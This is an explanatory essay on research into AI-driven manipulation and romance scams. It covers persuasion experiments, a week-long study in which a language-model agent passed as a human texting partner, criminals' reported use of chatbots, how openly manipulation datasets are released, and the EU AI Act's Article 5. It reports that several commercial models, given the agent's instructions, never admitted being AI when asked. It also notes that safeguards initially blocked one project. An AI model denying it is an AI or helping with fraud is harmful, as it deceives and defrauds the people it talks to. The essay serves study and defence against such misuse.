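In one experiment, each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, to a chatbot about something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a fundraiser about 7 pence more. The fundraisers came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

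Claude's task was to explain what a donation could achieve, so this was persuasion for a good cause and not evidence of manipulation. But a fraudster could ask a model to lie about what a payment would achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in their political conversations. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

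Most of the effect on political attitudes faded. Among people surveyed again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Fading is less reassuring for fraud than for politics, because a scammer may need only one payment.

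The bigger obstacle for a scammer is getting people to talk at all. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive system still needs access to the people it is meant to persuade, and that account verification may stop it from reaching some of them.

### A week with an automated romance scammer

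*Love, Lies, and Language Models* comes closer to an actual scam. For a week, 22 participants texted with two partners they believed were people, though one was a language-model agent. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

The agent succeeded with only 10 people (46 percent), and the human partners with 4 (18 percent). With so few participants, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 65 percent, and the human rate from 7 to 39 percent. They also recommended different apps. The agent recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, which some people may have found less useful. The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and participated as part of their regular work, while real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat.

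The study therefore shows that an automated agent can gain enough trust over a week for some people to do what it asks. It doesn't show that the agent would outperform professional scammers or persuade people to hand over their savings. Participants also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment skipped the stage when most targets of a real scam presumably stop replying.

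The models' safeguards did little to prevent deception. The researchers gave the agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model 100 times, in five different ways, whether it was an AI. None admitted it. Claude had refused to play an open scammer for COVA, but pretending to be a friendly person who texts every day involves no obvious crime. Newer models may behave differently.

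### What scam organisations use AI for

All 34 insiders who were asked about AI, in interviews from late 2024 onwards, said that workers in these organisations used ChatGPT every day. The workers used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Some managers had begun handing out collections of prompts that had worked well, which suggests that tested prompts have some value to criminals. Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than the models.

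These accounts come from people whom aid groups and survivor networks could reach, so they may not represent every compound. But AI companies describe much the same uses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts, apparently connected to Cambodia, that translated and wrote comments for a romance-baiting network. That August, Anthropic (2025) reported a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams, with over 10,000 monthly users. It offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the emotionally intelligent one. Some of those users may never have defrauded anyone, and the figure does not measure the number of victims.

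Later cases involve more automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia with both an automated chatbot and messages from people using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian town of Poipet, that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. The scammers' messages suggest they were in contact with hundreds of targets. Some messages mention victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

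General-purpose models already provide the translation, false identities, and conversation that these groups asked for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the groups the company banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a shortage of manipulative dialogues limited these groups.

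However, the reports can't show how much AI has increased fraud. A company sees only the cases it catches on its own service, so it misses scammers who run an open model on their own computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a network of fake dating apps, warns that its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse.

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The estimate doesn't measure how much harm these uses cause or prevent. One message that a scammer translates could cost someone their savings, while many of the checks probably involve messages that people already distrusted.

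### What projects have released

| Project | Dialogues | Prompts and generating code | Reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatbotManip | Public | Template printed in the paper | Better detection outweighs the risk, and the dataset is small |
| MentalMAD | ReaMent, its collection from web videos, is public | Code public, prompts printed in the paper | Existing datasets lacked real-world dialogues |
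| COVA | Promised on publication | Promised on publication | Reproducibility and further research |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Synthetic test dialogues public | Public for the test dialogues, withheld for the live agent | Risk of misuse, and participants' privacy |

Most of these teams have chosen open release and said little about misuse. Gao and colleagues present ReaMent as filling a gap in the available data. Lochstampfor and Roy list six limitations of COVA, none of which concerns misuse, although a commercial model's safeguards had blocked their first attempt. They plan to release the whole generation pipeline, including separate scammer templates for each of eight kinds of fraud. By contrast, Basta and colleagues released only the scam-baiters' side of their simulated phone calls.

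*Love, Lies, and Language Models* released its synthetic dialogues, the code that generated them and the code for testing filters. It withheld the live agent's code and instructions, the interview transcripts and the scammers' playbook. Other researchers can request the agent's code if they verify their identity and have ethical approval. The research team told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about the weaknesses in August 2025, before the paper appeared that December.

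This is the most carefully reasoned policy of the four, but the public code and dialogues probably reveal some of the playbook's contents, because the prompt for the synthetic dialogues asked for tactics drawn from it. They don't include the agent that could pass as a person for a week, which took the most engineering.

### The arguments for openness and restriction

Openness lets other people find mistakes. The published prompts revealed the rating line at the end of ChatbotManip's transcripts and the special quotation marks in the product-recommendation dataset of Deol and colleagues. Readers could not have spotted either problem from the reported scores alone.

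Public dialogues also let developers fix their filters. The researchers who tested the moderation tools wrote synthetic romance-baiting dialogues because ethics rules prevented them from sending real victims' conversations to outside companies. A developer can run a new filter on the same 250 dialogues and see whether it does better.

Someone who favours restriction can accept all this and answer that openness can be partial. Researchers could share sensitive material with reviewers and other research groups without putting it on the open web. The argument that a release adds little also applies only to one release at a time. Ten projects might each publish a small part of a working scam system, and together those parts could save a criminal months of work.

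The main argument for restriction is that researchers can't take back what they have published. If a model trained to manipulate turns out to be more effective than expected, they can delete their own copy but not everyone else's. The people most likely to suffer from a mistake, such as isolated older people, have no say in the decision. Researchers who hold material back can still publish it later.

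The argument for release is that delaying it also harms people. Criminals already have models, playbooks and feedback from real targets, while many defenders have no real conversations to learn from. Withholding synthetic dialogues would therefore hinder criminals much less than a small group trying to build a detector for a language that large companies neglect. Sharing the dialogues only on request also depends on someone still answering requests years later and judging fairly who is a genuine researcher.

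On present evidence, the case for release is stronger for dialogues and their labels than for systems that can talk to a target. A project can describe the parts of its prompts and show reviewers the full text without publishing wording that overcomes a model's refusals. That wording does not help a detector learn. Code for an automated scammer that can converse live should go only to researchers with a specific need for it, and releasing a model tuned to manipulate requires an even stronger reason. Whether to release a detector depends on whether letting people use it privately on their own devices is worth letting manipulators test their drafts against it.

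### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has prohibited some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, if the system works in the following way:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
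- It thereby leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with a condition of significant harm. Loneliness isn't on that list, so a romance scam would more naturally fall under the rule on deception, unless it exploited something like the victim's age or poverty.

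The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices explain how the Commission interprets these rules, though they don't bind the courts. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. One prohibited system they describe is a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative's voice to carry out a scam. Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

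### Does the law cover making the data?

The prohibition doesn't normally cover writing synthetic manipulative dialogues. When a model writes both sides of a conversation, or two models talk to each other, no real person makes a worse decision as a result, and the finished dataset isn't an AI system. Researchers therefore don't usually need an exemption to make or publish the dialogues, though data protection law still applies if they start from real people's conversations.

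The Act also has two exclusions for research. One of them, Article 2(6), covers AI systems and models, and their output, developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This would cover a manipulative model that a university built to study detection. It probably doesn't cover GPT-4o or Gemini, which companies built for general use, so ChatbotManip's legal position depends mainly on the absence of a real target.

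Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a system before it reaches the market or goes into service. Under this exemption, a company could build a manipulative chatbot internally and test its own detector. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that developers may experiment with techniques that could break Article 5 in a consumer product. However, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

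Experiments with people are less straightforward because they have a real target. According to the guidelines, the scientific exclusion permits research into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli. The week-long messaging experiment would probably qualify for the exclusion if run in the EU, since the researchers built the agent for that study, although the agent relied on commercial models. Even without the exclusion, persuading someone to install a harmless app is unlikely to count as significant harm.

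The EU AI Act's research exclusions don't cover other uses of the same system. If a scammer used a university's manipulative model on people in the EU, that use could break Article 5 even though the university's research was lawful. Releasing the model under an open-source licence wouldn't change this, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't apply to prohibited practices.

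The university's own legal position after such a release is less certain. Under the Act, placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A purely academic release may not meet that definition, but a company's release of the same model to promote its services might. Article 5 does little to deter a criminal network that is already breaking fraud laws. It most clearly affects companies that sell or operate chatbots, so most decisions about releasing research data are left to the researchers, their ethics boards and the venues that publish their work.
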